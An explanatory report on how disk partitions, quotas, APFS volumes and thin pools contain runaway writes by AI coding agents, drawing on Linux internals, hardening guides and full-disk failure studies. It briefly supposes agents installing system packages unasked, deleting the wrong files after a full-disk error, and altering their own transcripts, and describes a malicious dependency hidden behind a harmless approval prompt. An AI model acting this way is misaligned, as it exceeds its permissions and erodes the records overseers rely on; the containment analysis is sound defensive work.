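# Separate disk partitions as a model for containing what AI agents write

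## Partitions, full disks and AI agents that write files

Disk partitioning divides a storage device into regions that the operating system manages separately. Administrators of shared computers have long put users' documents and fast-growing files on their own partitions, so that a program that writes without stopping fills only that partition and not the space the operating system needs. AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by repeatedly issuing commands and reading the results, now write to the same disks. A coding agent on a programmer's laptop usually has access to a shell, the program that runs typed commands, and the same permissions as the programmer. How well partitions contain an agent's files depends on what the agent writes, where it writes them, and what on the disk counts as critical.

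### One Linux machine

The operating system treats a disk as a row of numbered blocks. A table on the disk records where each partition begins and ends. A partition is only a range of blocks until someone puts a filesystem on it. The filesystem records which blocks belong to which file, arranges files in directories and tracks free space.

Linux shows all its files in a single tree that starts at /, the root directory. Mounting a filesystem attaches it to a directory in that tree. If an administrator mounts a second partition at /home, everything that users save under /home goes to that partition, though someone browsing the directories sees no boundary. The table below shows a machine with four partitions, using the sizes suggested in the installation manual for Debian, a widely used Linux distribution.

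| Mounted at | What it holds | Debian's suggested size |
|---|---|---|
| / | System programs, libraries and configuration | 5–6 GB for a workstation or server |
| /home | Each user's personal files and settings | About 100 MB per user, more for media |
| /var | Changing data: databases, mail, logs, downloaded packages | 2–3 GB for a full installation in one session |
| /tmp | Temporary files | 40–100 MB |

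The figures come from an age of smaller disks, and agents outgrow some of them quickly.

Each of the four filesystems has its own free space. When a program writes to /home and no free block remains there, the write fails with the error "no space left on device" (ENOSPC), even if /var is nearly empty. The same error appears when a filesystem runs out of inodes, the records it keeps for each file. Many filesystems have a limited number of inodes, so a program that creates millions of tiny files can use them all up while the partition still has gigabytes free.

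A quota limits the space or the number of files that one user or group may use within a filesystem, and on some filesystems an administrator can also set one for a directory tree. Administrators usually pair a hard limit, which the system enforces, with a lower soft limit that triggers a warning. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent on a user's own machine operates with that user's privileges. The agent's files therefore belong to the user and count against the user's quota, and once the agent has used it up, the user cannot save anything either.

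### From minidisks to installers

The idea of partitioning a disk is about sixty years old. IBM's research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, conceived CP/CMS in 1964 and had it running in 1966, according to *The Origin of the VM/370 Time-sharing System*, a history by Creasy, one of the system's designers. Its control program made one mainframe behave like several computers, each of which needed disks. Giving every user a whole disk would have cost too much. IBM's *Operating Systems in a Virtual Machine* (1971), a manual for the version named CP-67, explains that each user instead got a "minidisk", a run of cylinders (groups of tracks) on a shared disk that behaved like a complete device. In the manual's example, the user has ten of a disk's 203 cylinders. If the user's system tried to reach past the edge of the minidisk, CP-67 returned an input/output error.

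The manual gave economy as the reason for the arrangement, but it also limited the damage from mistakes. Creasy notes that a user's programs could modify the operating system inside their own virtual machine without harming anyone else's, because the control program that enforced the boundaries ran underneath all of them. The manual also describes a gap in this protection. The label that identified a whole disk was in its first cylinder, so a user who reformatted a minidisk there could rewrite the label and disrupt everyone with space on the disk. IBM told its customers never to assign that cylinder to a user.

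Debian's installer offers three ready-made layouts: everything in one partition, a separate /home, or separate /home, /var and /tmp. It can also build them from logical volumes, which behave like partitions but are easy to resize later. The manual recommends a single partition for users who are unsure. Debian's *Recommended Partitioning Scheme* also recommends one for personal machines, and suggests more partitions for multi-user systems and those with plenty of disk space. Most Windows computers also keep the system and the user's data in one partition by default. A programmer's laptop, where coding agents do much of their work, therefore probably lacks the protection of separate partitions unless its owner chose to set them up.

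Administrators who separate their partitions rely on two claims. The first is that keeping user data apart from system data prevents the system partition from filling up and making the machine unusable. The second is that a runaway program that fills a non-system filesystem does not fill the critical ones. In Debian's example, a mail server mostly keeps working when spam fills its mail partition. The second claim covers only programs that write outside the system's own filesystems, so whether it covers an agent depends on how the agent works.

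### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the program that surrounds the model, combines the user's request with a list of available tools and a description of the working environment, and sends this to the model as a prompt. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as list a directory. The model has no direct access to the disk, so the harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model returns a final message, by which point it may have made hundreds of calls.

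The shell is the tool that matters most for storage. In Codex, a shell call includes a command, a working directory and a timeout. The timeout limits how long the command runs, but it only loosely limits how much the command writes, because a command can write gigabytes to a fast drive in a few seconds.

The output returned to the model includes error messages, so after a full-disk error, the model's next call might delete something or write to another directory. The prompt also has a maximum length. Bolin explains that when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. If that version omits the names of temporary files, the model no longer has them in its prompt when it needs to clean up.

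### What one coding task writes

Suppose a user of the example machine keeps a program written in Rust under /home and asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make the program save charts as image files. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides such work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and all three phases write to the disk.

The harness starts first. According to Anthropic's documentation, it keeps a transcript of the session, a history of the user's prompts and a small file that marks the session as running, all in a hidden folder, .claude, in the user's home directory. The model then calls a tool to read the source code. Reading changes nothing in the project, but it uses disk space because everything that passes through a tool goes into the transcript, including file contents and command output.

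Next the model edits the program's code in the project, and the harness keeps snapshots of files in its own folder. Because the program now needs an image library, the model adds one to the project's list of dependencies and runs `cargo build`, the standard command for compiling Rust code. Cargo downloads the library and its dependencies into a cache in the home directory. It puts the compiled output, which is often far larger than the source code, in a folder inside the project. The compiler and its helpers may leave intermediate files in /tmp.

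The build might fail because a system library is missing. If the agent has administrator rights, it can install the library with Debian's package manager, which stores the downloaded package under /var and unpacks it into /usr. In the example layout, /usr is on the root filesystem, so the agent would be writing to the partition that the layout is meant to protect, even though nobody asked it to change the system.

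To check its work, the model writes a short script and produces a few trial images. For users who sign in with a Claude account and use Anthropic's own service, Claude Code provides a scratchpad for such files, a directory under /tmp on Linux where the model can write without asking permission. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished, but most of the files remain. By default, the harness deletes each transcript and its scratchpad after 30 days, though the operating system may clear /tmp sooner. The build output stays until someone removes it.

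### Three writers

The edited code and the test script come from commands the model chose, which specified both where to write and what to write. A file that the model types out in full can be no longer than the text it generates, but a short shell command can write much more. For example, `cat /dev/zero > /home/ana/fill` keeps adding zeros until the filesystem is full or it reaches a quota. Zhong and colleagues explain that a harness can check the path whenever the model uses a built-in editing tool, because the harness performs the edit itself. Those checks do not apply to shell commands, which run outside the harness.

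The programs that those commands start are a separate writer, because neither the model nor the user sees in advance what they will do. The command `cargo build`, for example, doesn't specify which files will be written or how large they will be. Zhong and colleagues describe a project with a malicious dependency, whose build script reads the user's secret login key and alters the shell's configuration while the approval prompt shows only a harmless-looking build command. A build can also write more than expected without any malice, since one new dependency may bring in dozens of others. Package managers routinely write to shared directories outside the project too, so confining the agent to its project folder would break some legitimate work.

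The harness writes files even without a tool call, so telling the model to use little disk space does not stop the harness from keeping records. In Anthropic's terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. In October 2025, the software developer Simon Willison found 379 MB of Claude Code session logs on his machine, nearly four times what Debian's manual allots for all of a user's files. Willison (2025) also objected to the automatic deletion of these logs and published a setting that postpones it for 274 years. Even the default setting leaves some files in place. According to Anthropic's documentation, the clean-up pauses if the harness cannot safely work out the retention period, and it never removes the memory dumps a user can create for debugging.

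Other products keep their records in similar places. Codex stores its history, logs and caches in a hidden folder in the home directory, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, and Moonshot AI's *Data locations* describes a similar folder for Kimi Code. All of these locations can be changed, so an administrator could put the harness's folder on its own partition without moving the user's projects.

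### What "critical" can mean

In the traditional argument for partitions, the critical resource is the operating system, meaning the files the machine needs to start, accept a login and run its services. These files are on / and partly on /var. Losing them stops all work on the machine, but the owner can usually reinstall them.

Reinstalling the system can't restore a user's photographs or a week of code that exists in only one copy. These files are in /home, on the same partition as the agent's project. Filling /home prevents the user from saving new work there but doesn't by itself erase existing files. However, an agent with the user's permissions can also delete or overwrite those files, and free space doesn't prevent that.

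Agents save their own state. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a database that Codex uses for resumable work, and Claude Code stores login credentials, the memory of its helper agents and the state of background sessions. If these files are damaged, the user may only have to log in again, or may lose the progress of a job that has run for many hours.

The logs that people use to check an agent are critical for that purpose, even though the machine runs without them. A transcript is often the best evidence of which command did the damage, and a harness that cannot append to it leaves a gap in the record. Anthropic states that only ordinary file permissions protect transcripts, so an agent running as the user can alter or delete them unless a sandbox prevents it.

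By default, the user's documents, the agent's saved state and the transcripts are all stored under /home. Putting /home on a separate partition prevents these files from filling the operating system's partition, but they still share free space with the agent's output.

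## How a partition stops a runaway write, and what this predicts for an agent

A partition contains a runaway write because each filesystem counts only its own free space. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example runs `cat /dev/zero > /home/ana/fill` under Ana's account. The kernel, the core of the operating system, sends all of the command's output to the filesystem mounted at /home.

### A write that finds no room

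The program `cat` hands the kernel a chunk of zeros to add to the file. The blocks that the file already occupies are full, so the filesystem must find new ones. On ext4, Debian's default filesystem, one comparison usually decides whether it can. In the Linux kernel's *ext4* code, the write goes ahead if

free ≥ requested + promised + reserved

Here "free" is the number of free blocks in this filesystem, and "requested" is the number the new data needs. "Promised" counts blocks for data the kernel has accepted but still holds in memory, and "reserved" counts blocks that ordinary programs may not use.

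As the file grows, the free count falls. When the comparison fails, the kernel refuses the write and returns the full-disk error. According to *write(2)*, the Linux manual page for this request, the kernel can also write only some of the bytes if the disk runs short of space. A program that doesn't check how many bytes the kernel accepted may carry on as if it had saved the whole file. In this example, `cat` prints the error and exits, and the harness passes the message to the model.

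The kernel checks a write to /home only against the free space on /home, so the system can keep writing to / and /var after /home fills up. It applies the same check to the model's commands, the programs they start and the harness, regardless of why they are writing.

A full filesystem still allows reading and deleting. On ext4, a program can usually overwrite existing blocks too, because that takes no new ones.

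A filesystem can run out of inodes while it still has free blocks. Ts'o's *mke2fs(8)* (2025), the manual page for the program that creates ext4 filesystems, describes a ratio that determines the number of inodes, one for every so many bytes of disk. Nobody can change the ratio once the filesystem exists. At one inode per 16,384 bytes, a common setting, a 20 GB filesystem has about 1.2 million inodes. An agent that creates 4 KB files would use them all after writing about 5 GB. If it responded to the full-disk error by checking the free space, it would find most of the partition empty and might look for the fault elsewhere.

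### The space reserved for root

By default, ext4 reserves 5% of its blocks for root, the administrator's account. Ts'o says the reserve lets system programs that run as root, such as the system logger, continue after ordinary programs can no longer write. He says it also limits fragmentation, the scattering of a file's blocks across the disk.

When a write fails the first comparison, the kernel checks whether the program may use the reserve. The code in Göttsche's *ext4* patch (2025) allows this if the program runs as the designated user (normally root), belongs to a designated group, or holds CAP_SYS_RESOURCE, a permission to exceed certain limits. It also allows some requests that the kernel itself has marked.

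An agent that runs under Ana's account passes none of these tests. If Ana lets it use `sudo`, which runs a command as root, the same write goes through and continues until it has used up the reserve too, which is only about 1 GB on a 20 GB filesystem. The larger problem is that an agent with administrator rights can write to the system's own partitions, as one did in the earlier example.

### What the hardening guides recommend

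Hardening guides tell administrators how to configure a machine so that attacks and accidents do less damage. Debian's *3.2.1. Choose an intelligent partition scheme* recommends a separate partition for any directory tree that users can write to, including /home, /tmp and /var/tmp, so that a user is less likely to fill / and make the system unusable. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, gives similar advice for physical machines in *Chapter 1. Securing RHEL during and right after installation*. It warns that if /tmp is part of the root filesystem, a flood of temporary files can make the system unstable and crash it. For the current version, Red Hat's *17.5. Configuring manual partitioning* still recommends a dedicated filesystem for /home.

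The US military's configuration rules for the same system focus more on protecting records. According to STIG Viewer's *RHEL 10 must use a separate file system for user home directories* (2026), a separate /home stops users from easily filling the partitions that hold logs and audit data. It also lets the administrator apply stricter options to /home alone. The rule's example includes `noexec`, which prevents programs stored there from running directly. That option would be a serious obstacle for a coding agent. Cargo runs helper programs from inside the project folder, so many Cargo builds under /home would fail.

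The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, publishes benchmarks that many companies use to check their machines. Tenable's *1.1.10 Ensure separate partition exists for /var* reproduces the CIS reasoning that system services store changing data in /var, that some directories there may be open to every user, and that /var can fill the whole disk unless it has its own partition. According to Debian, when incoming mail fills a /var partition, the system stops creating log entries and cannot install packages, and some programs may not start. A full /var is therefore a serious failure even if / has plenty of room.

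An agent that runs under an ordinary account writes mostly to /home and /tmp, so the guides' advice about those two directories matters more for it than their advice about /var, at least until someone gives it root permissions.

### When the audit partition is full

Many Linux servers keep an audit log, a record of events such as who opened a protected file. A program called auditd writes the log, normally under /var/log/audit. CIS recommends a separate partition for it, and Tenable's *1.1.2.7.1 Ensure separate partition exists for /var/log/audit* gives two reasons. Without a separate partition, the log can grow until it fills the disk, and other programs can fill the disk and trigger whatever auditd does when it runs low on space.

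The administrator chooses that response. Steve Grubb's manual page *auditd.conf*, on man.cx, describes settings for an early warning, for a lower level of free space that should be the last chance to act, and for a full partition. At each level, auditd can do nothing, send a warning, delete the oldest records, run a script or stop recording. It can also shut the machine down or switch it to single-user mode, in which only an administrator at the console can work.

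For sites that must deny access when they cannot keep a record, Grubb suggests sending an email at the early warning, switching to single-user mode at the lower level, and ending all access when the partition is full. He also recommends giving the log its own partition, so that auditd measures the space accurately and no other process uses it up.

CIS makes a similar choice for high-security systems. Tenable's *4.1.2.3 Ensure system is disabled when audit logs are full* reasons that the risk of failing to detect unauthorised access outweighs the benefit of keeping the system available. A later version, Tenable's *CIS Red Hat EL8 Server v3.0.0 L2.audit*, keeps that rationale but accepts an email or a script as the response to the early warning. *Configure auditd admin_space_left Action on Low Disk Space*, a rule from the monitoring company Datadog, recommends single-user mode but adds that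 for some systems, staying available matters more than logging every action.

If auditd is set to halt the system when disk space runs out, an agent on a machine with one partition could shut down the computer just by filling /home. A separate audit partition removes that risk, but the agent can still fill that partition indirectly, because the commands it runs may generate audit records. If auditd is instead set to make room by deleting the oldest records, a long burst of activity could erase the evidence of what the agent did first.

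The designer of an agent's harness has to make the same choice about transcripts. If the harness stops the agent when it can no longer write to the transcript, a full disk ends the job, even one that has run for hours. If the harness lets the agent continue, the agent acts without a record until someone frees space. Stopping is the better default for an agent that can change important files, because nobody can reconstruct the missing part of the transcript later.

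### The case against more partitions

Debian's own guide qualifies its main argument by noting that a user cannot completely fill / anyway, because some space is reserved for root. On a 400 GB ext4 filesystem, the default reserve is 20 GB. A single-partition machine therefore has some protection against an agent that lacks root permissions.

That protection has gaps. Databases and web servers usually run under their own accounts, so they fail along with the user's programs. The reserve covers blocks but not inodes, so an agent that creates millions of tiny files can stop even root from creating new ones. It is also a feature of ext4 and its relatives, while the example in the US military's rule uses XFS. Besides protecting logging, the reserve helps limit fragmentation, which tends to rise sharply once a disk is 90–95% full (Ts'o, 2005, *mke2fs options for very large filesystems*). Administrators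 who reduce the reserve to gain space lose some of both benefits.

Another objection is that separate partitions can make filesystems harder to resize. CIS acknowledges that people often resize filesystems on cloud servers, and that doing so with separate partitions can require extra tools, which may introduce security problems of their own. Red Hat treats separate partitions as optional on virtual machines and in the cloud, because the administrator can enlarge the disk when / begins to fill. It advises monitoring / so that the administrator can act in time. *Separate file systems / volumes / partitions for the OS?*, a discussion on Red Hat's site, was started by an administrator who was leaning towards one large root partition, since most cloud providers supply their system images that way and changing each image takes work. Red Hat itself cautions that unnecessary mount points make storage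 harder to administer.

Monitoring works if a person or program can react before the space runs out. That is a reasonable assumption for a database that grows by a few gigabytes a week, but much less reasonable for a command that writes a hundred megabytes every second.

Separate partitions can also leave free space on one partition that the other can't use. In *Reasoning for seperating /var from /*, another administrator compares a single 20 GB filesystem with a 15 GB / and a 5 GB /var. The split stops either one from filling the other but makes it more likely that one of them will fill. The administrator had heard that a full / makes the kernel crash but had never seen it happen, and thought that a full / would add only a little to the harm of a full /var.

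This is a good argument against separating / from /var, because the system needs both. It is a weaker argument against a partition that holds only an agent's work. If that partition fills, the agent's task fails, but the machine can still run. Someone must still guess the partition's size in advance, which is difficult for builds.

### What a boundary can divide

People often speak of "separate storage" as if it were one property. A boundary between an agent and the rest of a machine can divide at least five things:

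- **Names**: each side has its own place in the directory tree, so that a file on one side doesn't collide with a file of the same name on the other.
- **Permissions**: the system can apply different rules on each side about who may read, write or run files.
- **Capacity**: each side has its own limit on how much it can store.
- **Bandwidth**: each side has its own share of the speed at which the drive reads and writes.
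- **Write endurance**: each side has its own share of the total data that a solid-state drive (SSD) can absorb before it wears out.

A fixed partition separates file names more thoroughly than a directory does. A hard link, which gives an existing file a second name, cannot cross from one filesystem to another. Debian lists this as a benefit because some attacks depend on a user making a hard link to a system file. A partition can also have its own permissions, set through options such as `noexec`, and it has its own capacity, but it shares the physical drive with the other partitions.

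On a hard disk, all partitions share the same moving heads. The Eclectic Light Company's *Take control of disks using APFS* (2025) reports a test of a 2 TB disk in which the outer third delivered more than 130 MB/s and the inner third less than 100 MB/s. A partition's position therefore affects its speed, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the disk's throughput when another partition is busy. An SSD's built-in software doesn't distinguish between partitions and spreads wear across the whole drive. Many consumer drives also take their fast write cache from anywhere on the drive. An agent that writes heavily inside its own partition can therefore slow down the system's writes and wear out the memory that the system uses.

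A drive can wear out while its free space stays the same. For example, a program that rewrote the same 1 GB file at 100 MB/s would never use more than about 1 GB of space, but it would write 8.6 TB a day. A drive rated for 600 TB of writes would reach that limit in about ten weeks.

### Boundaries that share free space

On a Mac, volumes can look like separate partitions without dividing the disk's capacity. Apple File System (APFS) groups volumes into a container, which is a partition of fixed size. Apple's *Add, delete, or erase APFS volumes in Disk Utility on Mac* explains that the volumes in a container share its free space and take more as they need it. macOS keeps system files on one volume and data on another, but an agent that fills the data volume uses up the free space of every volume in the container.

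The owner can give each volume in a container a quota size, which limits how much it can store, and a reserve size, which guarantees it a minimum amount of space whatever the others store. A fixed partition does both, because its size limits the programs that write inside it and programs outside can't take its space. Quotas alone may not keep space free for every volume, since three agent volumes with quotas of 200 GB each can still fill a 500 GB container.

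The Eclectic Light Company notes that the owner can choose these sizes only when creating a volume, and cannot set a quota on the startup disk's data volume. Since home directories are normally on that volume, an owner who wants to limit a coding agent has to create another volume with a quota and move the agent's work there. The owner can instead add an empty volume with a reserve and delete it in an emergency to free some space, though this doesn't keep the other volumes from filling up.

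Linux has a similar arrangement called thin provisioning. An ordinary logical volume receives all its blocks when the administrator creates it. A thin volume has a stated size but takes blocks from a shared pool only as programs write to it. According to Debian's *lvmthin(7)*, the stated size can be much larger than the physical space in the pool. The filesystem's usual comparison may therefore show plenty of free blocks when the pool has none left.

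Red Hat's *LVM* support article describes a server in this condition. Its root volume had a stated size of 13.2 GB and was less than half full, but the pool beneath it had only 6.78 GB and was full. The server failed to start normally and went into emergency mode.

A full pool can also take longer than a full partition to return an error. By default, the pool holds new writes for up to 60 seconds in case someone adds space, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Thin provisioning*. Thornber introduced that time limit in *dm thin* because programs waiting on a full pool could pile up and make the whole system unavailable. If an agent's command hangs in this way, the harness may time it out before any full-disk error appears, and the model would then have little reason to suspect the disk.

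Developers differ somewhat on how serious it is for a pool to run out of space. Debian's manual page warns that the pool may suffer damage that is difficult or impossible to repair. A participant in *Is thin provisioning still experimental?*, a discussion on the developers' mailing list, thought that running out of data space was not a huge problem for someone who manages the pool closely. But they advised against ever running out of metadata space, where the pool records which blocks belong to which volume. According to the kernel documentation, if the metadata fills up, the pool returns errors until an administrator takes it offline and repairs it, and some writes that programs had treated as complete may be missing.

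An administrator can have Linux enlarge a pool automatically when its usage passes a chosen threshold. This helps with ordinary growth, but it requires free space elsewhere on the machine, and a program that never stops writing will use that up too.

The table compares these arrangements. A "maximum" limits the writer, and a "guaranteed minimum" protects space from other writers.

| Boundary | Names | Permissions | Capacity | Bandwidth and endurance |
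|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary directory | Divided | Can differ | Shared | Shared |
| User quota | Shared | Shared | Maximum only | Shared |
| Fixed partition | Divided | Can differ | Maximum and guaranteed minimum | Shared |
| APFS volume, default settings | Divided | Can differ | Shared | Shared |
| APFS volume with a quota | Divided | Can differ | Maximum only | Shared |
| APFS volume with a reserve | Divided | Can differ | Guaranteed minimum only | Shared |
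| Thin volume | Divided | Can differ | Maximum only, and it may exceed the pool | Shared |
| Separate physical drive | Divided | Can differ | Maximum and guaranteed minimum | Mostly divided |

### Two hypothetical examples

As a first example, suppose an agent starts a command that writes 100 MB/s without stopping. If the agent shares 400 GB of free space with the rest of the machine, the space lasts 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes. After that, every program that needs new space there fails. If the agent has its own 20 GB volume, that volume fills in 200 seconds, and the other 380 GB remain available to the rest of the machine.

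The small volume fills twenty times sooner, leaving a person far less time to intervene. That matters less because the failure stops the runaway command without using up anyone else's space. With shared space, someone has 67 minutes to prevent a failure of the whole machine. A monitor that runs hourly might check the disk only a few minutes before it fills. If it last ran just before the command began, its next check would leave about seven minutes. However, a legitimate task that needs 25 GB would also fail on the small volume, while it would have finished in the shared space.

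The second example shows how much disk space fixed partitions can leave unused. A company runs fifty agents on one server. Each agent usually needs 2 GB but needs 20 GB at its peak, perhaps during a large build. Fixed partitions must be large enough for the peak, so they take 50 × 20 = 1,000 GB. The agents normally use 100 GB in total, so about 90% of the space is empty most of the time.

The company could instead give all fifty agents a shared pool of 300 GB. When eleven agents peak at once, they use 220 GB and the other 39 use 78 GB, or 298 GB in total. If a twelfth agent peaks, demand rises to 240 + 76 = 316 GB and the pool runs out. Then all fifty agents may be unable to write, including the 38 that are using only 2 GB each.

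Whether the pool is worthwhile depends on how often the agents' peaks coincide. If each of the fifty agents spent 5% of its time at its peak, independently of the others, the chance of twelve or more peaking at a given moment would be about 1 in 200,000. But agents on one server are often not independent. If the company updates a shared library and all fifty agents rebuild their projects, they peak together and the calculation no longer applies.

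With the other 49 agents at 2 GB each, a runaway agent writing at 100 MB/s could fill the remaining 202 GB by itself in a little over half an hour. A quota of 20 GB per agent would stop it at the level of a normal peak. The company would then keep most of the saving from the pool and be protected against a single runaway, though not against a dozen agents peaking together. Operators of agent sandboxes choose between much the same arrangements when they set disk limits.

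### Five predictions

If this account of the mechanism is right, we should be able to predict what an agent's runaway writing will and will not damage.

1. **If the agent's storage has its own reserved capacity, the system outside it survives.** The agent's writes change only the free count of its own filesystem, so programs that store their data elsewhere can continue. This assumes that the agent has no route to the outside, such as root's permissions or a service that writes to /var on its behalf. A crash of the operating system after an agent had filled only its own fixed partition would count against the prediction, unless the system depended on something stored there.

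2. **Whatever shares the filled space fails.** Being important gives a file no special claim to the remaining blocks. In the default layout, new transcript entries, the agent's saved state and the user's unsaved work will all fail along with the agent's command. Programs may still be able to read their files, so some failures will appear only when a program next tries to save. On ext4, root's programs may last a little longer because of the reserve.

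3. **A boundary without reserved capacity does not prevent filling.** A separate directory, an APFS volume with default settings or a thin volume in an overcommitted pool can keep an agent's files apart from everyone else's while all of them draw on the same free blocks. The same should hold for a container, a common way to isolate a program, if its changes go to the host's disk without a limit. A rule on which paths the agent may write to doesn't help either, because an agent can fill a disk from inside a single permitted folder.

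4. **Data on the agent's own side has no protection against deletion and overwriting.** The filesystem's comparison applies only to requests for new blocks. Deleting a file requests none and increases the free count, so a capacity limit has no reason to block it. The limit might even lead to some deletions: a model that reads "no space left on device" may decide to clear out files, and it could choose the wrong ones. Only permissions, or a copy that the agent cannot reach, would protect the user's work from this.

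5. **A storage boundary does not limit resources that are off the disk.** An agent can use up the machine's memory or keep its processors busy while it writes almost nothing. It can also use the network heavily, or run up a bill for a paid online service. The free count in its filesystem is no guide to any of this. A machine that remains healthy according to its disk monitor could therefore become unusable, or expensive, because of an agent that never came near its storage limit.

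## Experiments and accidents with full storage in ordinary software

The first three predictions are about filesystems, so they can be tested on software without any AI. Some researchers have injected storage errors into working programs, and some organisations have published accounts of their own failures. Injected faults are good for revealing a mechanism, because the experimenter knows exactly what failed and can repeat the run with one thing changed. Accident reports can reveal combinations of faults that nobody thought to inject. Neither kind of evidence can be used to estimate how often disks fill up in practice, because experimenters cause the faults themselves and organisations publicly explain only a few of their failures.

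### How databases react to a full disk

Ganesan, Alagappan and colleagues (2017), in *Redundancy Does Not Imply Fault Tolerance*, tested eight widely used storage systems, including the databases MongoDB, Redis and Cassandra. Each ran as a cluster of three computers, or nodes, with a copy of the data on every node. If one node fails, the other two should keep working.

The researchers placed their own filesystem, errfs, between each program and its disk. In each run, errfs introduced one fault on one node while the cluster read, added or changed an item. To imitate a full disk, it skipped a write that needed new space and returned a disk-full or quota-exceeded error. Every later request for space on that node also failed. In other runs, errfs corrupted data or returned read and write errors. The researchers expected the cluster to stay available, keep all its data and return correct answers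 despite any single fault.

Most often, the program on the affected node crashed. LogCabin, which stores settings for other distributed systems, crashed on every space error. MongoDB also crashed on most errors, but users' queries failed instead when it ran out of space while adding to its journal (a log of recent changes). Restarting a crashed program doesn't free any space, so a node with a full disk can crash repeatedly until a person intervenes.

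ZooKeeper, another store for settings, crashed because of the way it tried to recover from a full disk. When it had no room to write a small status file, it deleted the file, created a new one and tried again, without closing the old one. It repeated these steps until it reached Linux's limit on how many files a program can have open at once. A check of the disk would not have revealed that ZooKeeper had reached this limit.

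The other nodes could often, but not always, take over from a crashed one. The tested version of Redis did not choose a new leader automatically, so a storage error that crashed the leader made the whole cluster unavailable. In ZooKeeper, an ordinary write error at the wrong moment stopped the part of the leader that processed changes, but another part kept signalling to the other nodes that the leader was running, so they never replaced it. Users could still read data, but nobody could write any until someone intervened. Users had also encountered this bug in practice, and the developers have since fixed it.

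These results support the second prediction, that whatever shares the filled space fails. They also show that the damage can reach computers with plenty of free space if they depend on the full one. The evidence for the first prediction is less direct. Only the database's own data went through errfs, so the set-up resembled a full data partition next to a healthy system partition. However, the researchers recorded how the database behaved but not whether the rest of the machine kept working.

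The software dates from 2016 or earlier, and its developers may have fixed other bugs since. The experiments were also an easy test for the databases, because only one node ever had a fault. In a real cluster, nodes that store the same data on disks of the same size are likely to fill up at about the same time.

An agent's harness could fail in the same ways. For example, if it keeps retrying a failed write to its transcript, it may use up a resource other than disk space.

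### What files on one filesystem share

Files on the same filesystem share disk structures as well as free space. A single disk block may hold the inodes of several unrelated files, so damage to that block affects all of them. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) studied how such sharing spreads the effects of a local fault across the filesystem in *Physical Disentanglement in a Container-Based File System*.

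They first searched the source code of three Linux filesystems for places that responded to a fault by crashing the machine or making the entire filesystem read-only. Across 14 versions of Linux, ext4 averaged 341 places that could crash the machine and 161 that could make the filesystem read-only. These figures count lines of code, not failures, and most of the lines may never run. Still, they suggest that ext4's developers often had no way to confine a fault to the files it affected.

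The researchers then modified ext3, the predecessor of ext4, to create a filesystem called IceFS. IceFS lets a user turn a directory into a "cube" with its own blocks and bookkeeping. The researchers injected nearly 200 faults, such as damaged records and failed memory requests, into both filesystems. On ext3, every fault caused a crash or another failure of the whole filesystem. IceFS confined every one to a single cube, although it could not confine certain faults that occur while the filesystem is being mounted. The researchers had picked faults that ext3 already detected, so this result doesn't mean that every possible fault would stay inside its cube.

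One experiment used a setup similar to a server that gives each agent a virtual machine. The host stored the disks of ten virtual machines as 20 GB files on one ext3 filesystem, and three of the machines were running. After 50 seconds, the researchers injected a fault into one disk file. The host's filesystem became read-only and all three machines shut down. Checking and repairing the filesystem took 496 seconds, and restarting the machines took another 68. When each disk file was in its own cube, the other two machines kept running while the host repaired the damaged cube in 74 seconds and restarted the affected machine in 39.

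Sharing a filesystem can also slow programs down even when nothing is wrong. The ext3 filesystem keeps a journal of recent changes for crash recovery, and it groups all the changes from a few seconds into one batch. A program that needs its own file saved to disk immediately may have to wait for other programs' data in the same batch. Lu and colleagues ran a database, SQLite, alongside a simulated mail server on one SSD. The database wrote large amounts of data without waiting for it to reach the disk, while the mail server made many small writes and waited for each.

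| Arrangement | Database (MB/s) | Mail server (MB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Each program running alone on ext3 | 146.7 | 20 |
| Both on one ext3 filesystem | 76.1 | 1.9 |
| Each on its own ext3 partition | 122.7 | 9.2 |
| Each in its own IceFS cube | 120.6 | 9.8 |

Separate partitions made the mail server almost five times as fast as it had been on the shared filesystem, even though both partitions were on the same SSD. It was still less than half as fast as when it ran alone. A partition therefore gives a program some protection from other programs' writes, even though it reserves no share of the drive's speed. The benefit depends on the workload. When four copies of the mail server ran at once on an SSD, their combined throughput was 40.8 MB/s on one filesystem but only 30.6 MB/s on four partitions, because each filesystem flushed the drive's cache separately.

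None of the injected faults was a full-disk error, so the study doesn't directly test what happens when a partition fills. It does show a limit to the first prediction, because partitions on one machine share a kernel. A serious enough fault in the code for one filesystem can crash the operating system and make every partition unavailable. Running out of space shouldn't normally cause such a crash, but partitions offer no protection if it does.

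IceFS also illustrates the third prediction, that a boundary without reserved capacity does not prevent the disk from filling. Its cubes have no fixed size, and one that needs more space takes any free group of blocks on the disk. Lu and colleagues count this as an advantage over partitions, but it also lets a runaway program in one cube fill the disk for all the others.

More recent studies of containers have found similar sharing. Anjali and Swift (2025), in *Locked In, Leaked Out*, traced locks in the Linux kernel, which make one program wait while another changes shared data. The two most common sources of interference between programs were the filesystem journal and the part of the kernel that allocates memory. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, while a virtual machine has its own. Gao, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Houdini’s Escape*, found that shared kernel services can use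 disk bandwidth for one container without counting it towards that container's limit. In their tests, the disk performance of some workloads in neighbouring containers fell by 95%.

### Toyota's parts-order servers

In August 2023, Toyota stopped production in Japan because the servers that processed its parts orders had failed. TechRadar's *Toyota suffered a major outage after its servers ran out of storage* reported that the stoppage affected 28 assembly lines across all 14 of the company's Japanese plants.

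Toyota gave the cause in a statement the following month. On 27 August, during regular maintenance, staff deleted and reorganised data that had built up in the database. A shortage of disk space caused an error that stopped the system. The backup ran on the same system and failed in a similar way, so Toyota could not switch to it. On 29 August the company moved the data to a server with more capacity, and the plants restarted the next day. Toyota also said that no cyberattack was involved and that it had reproduced the failure to check its explanation.

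A job meant to delete data can run out of space, because databases often need extra room to log each deletion or to build a tidier copy of a table before discarding the old one. Toyota didn't say whether this happened, but it would fit the account. If cleanup is left until a disk is nearly full, there may not be enough room to do it.

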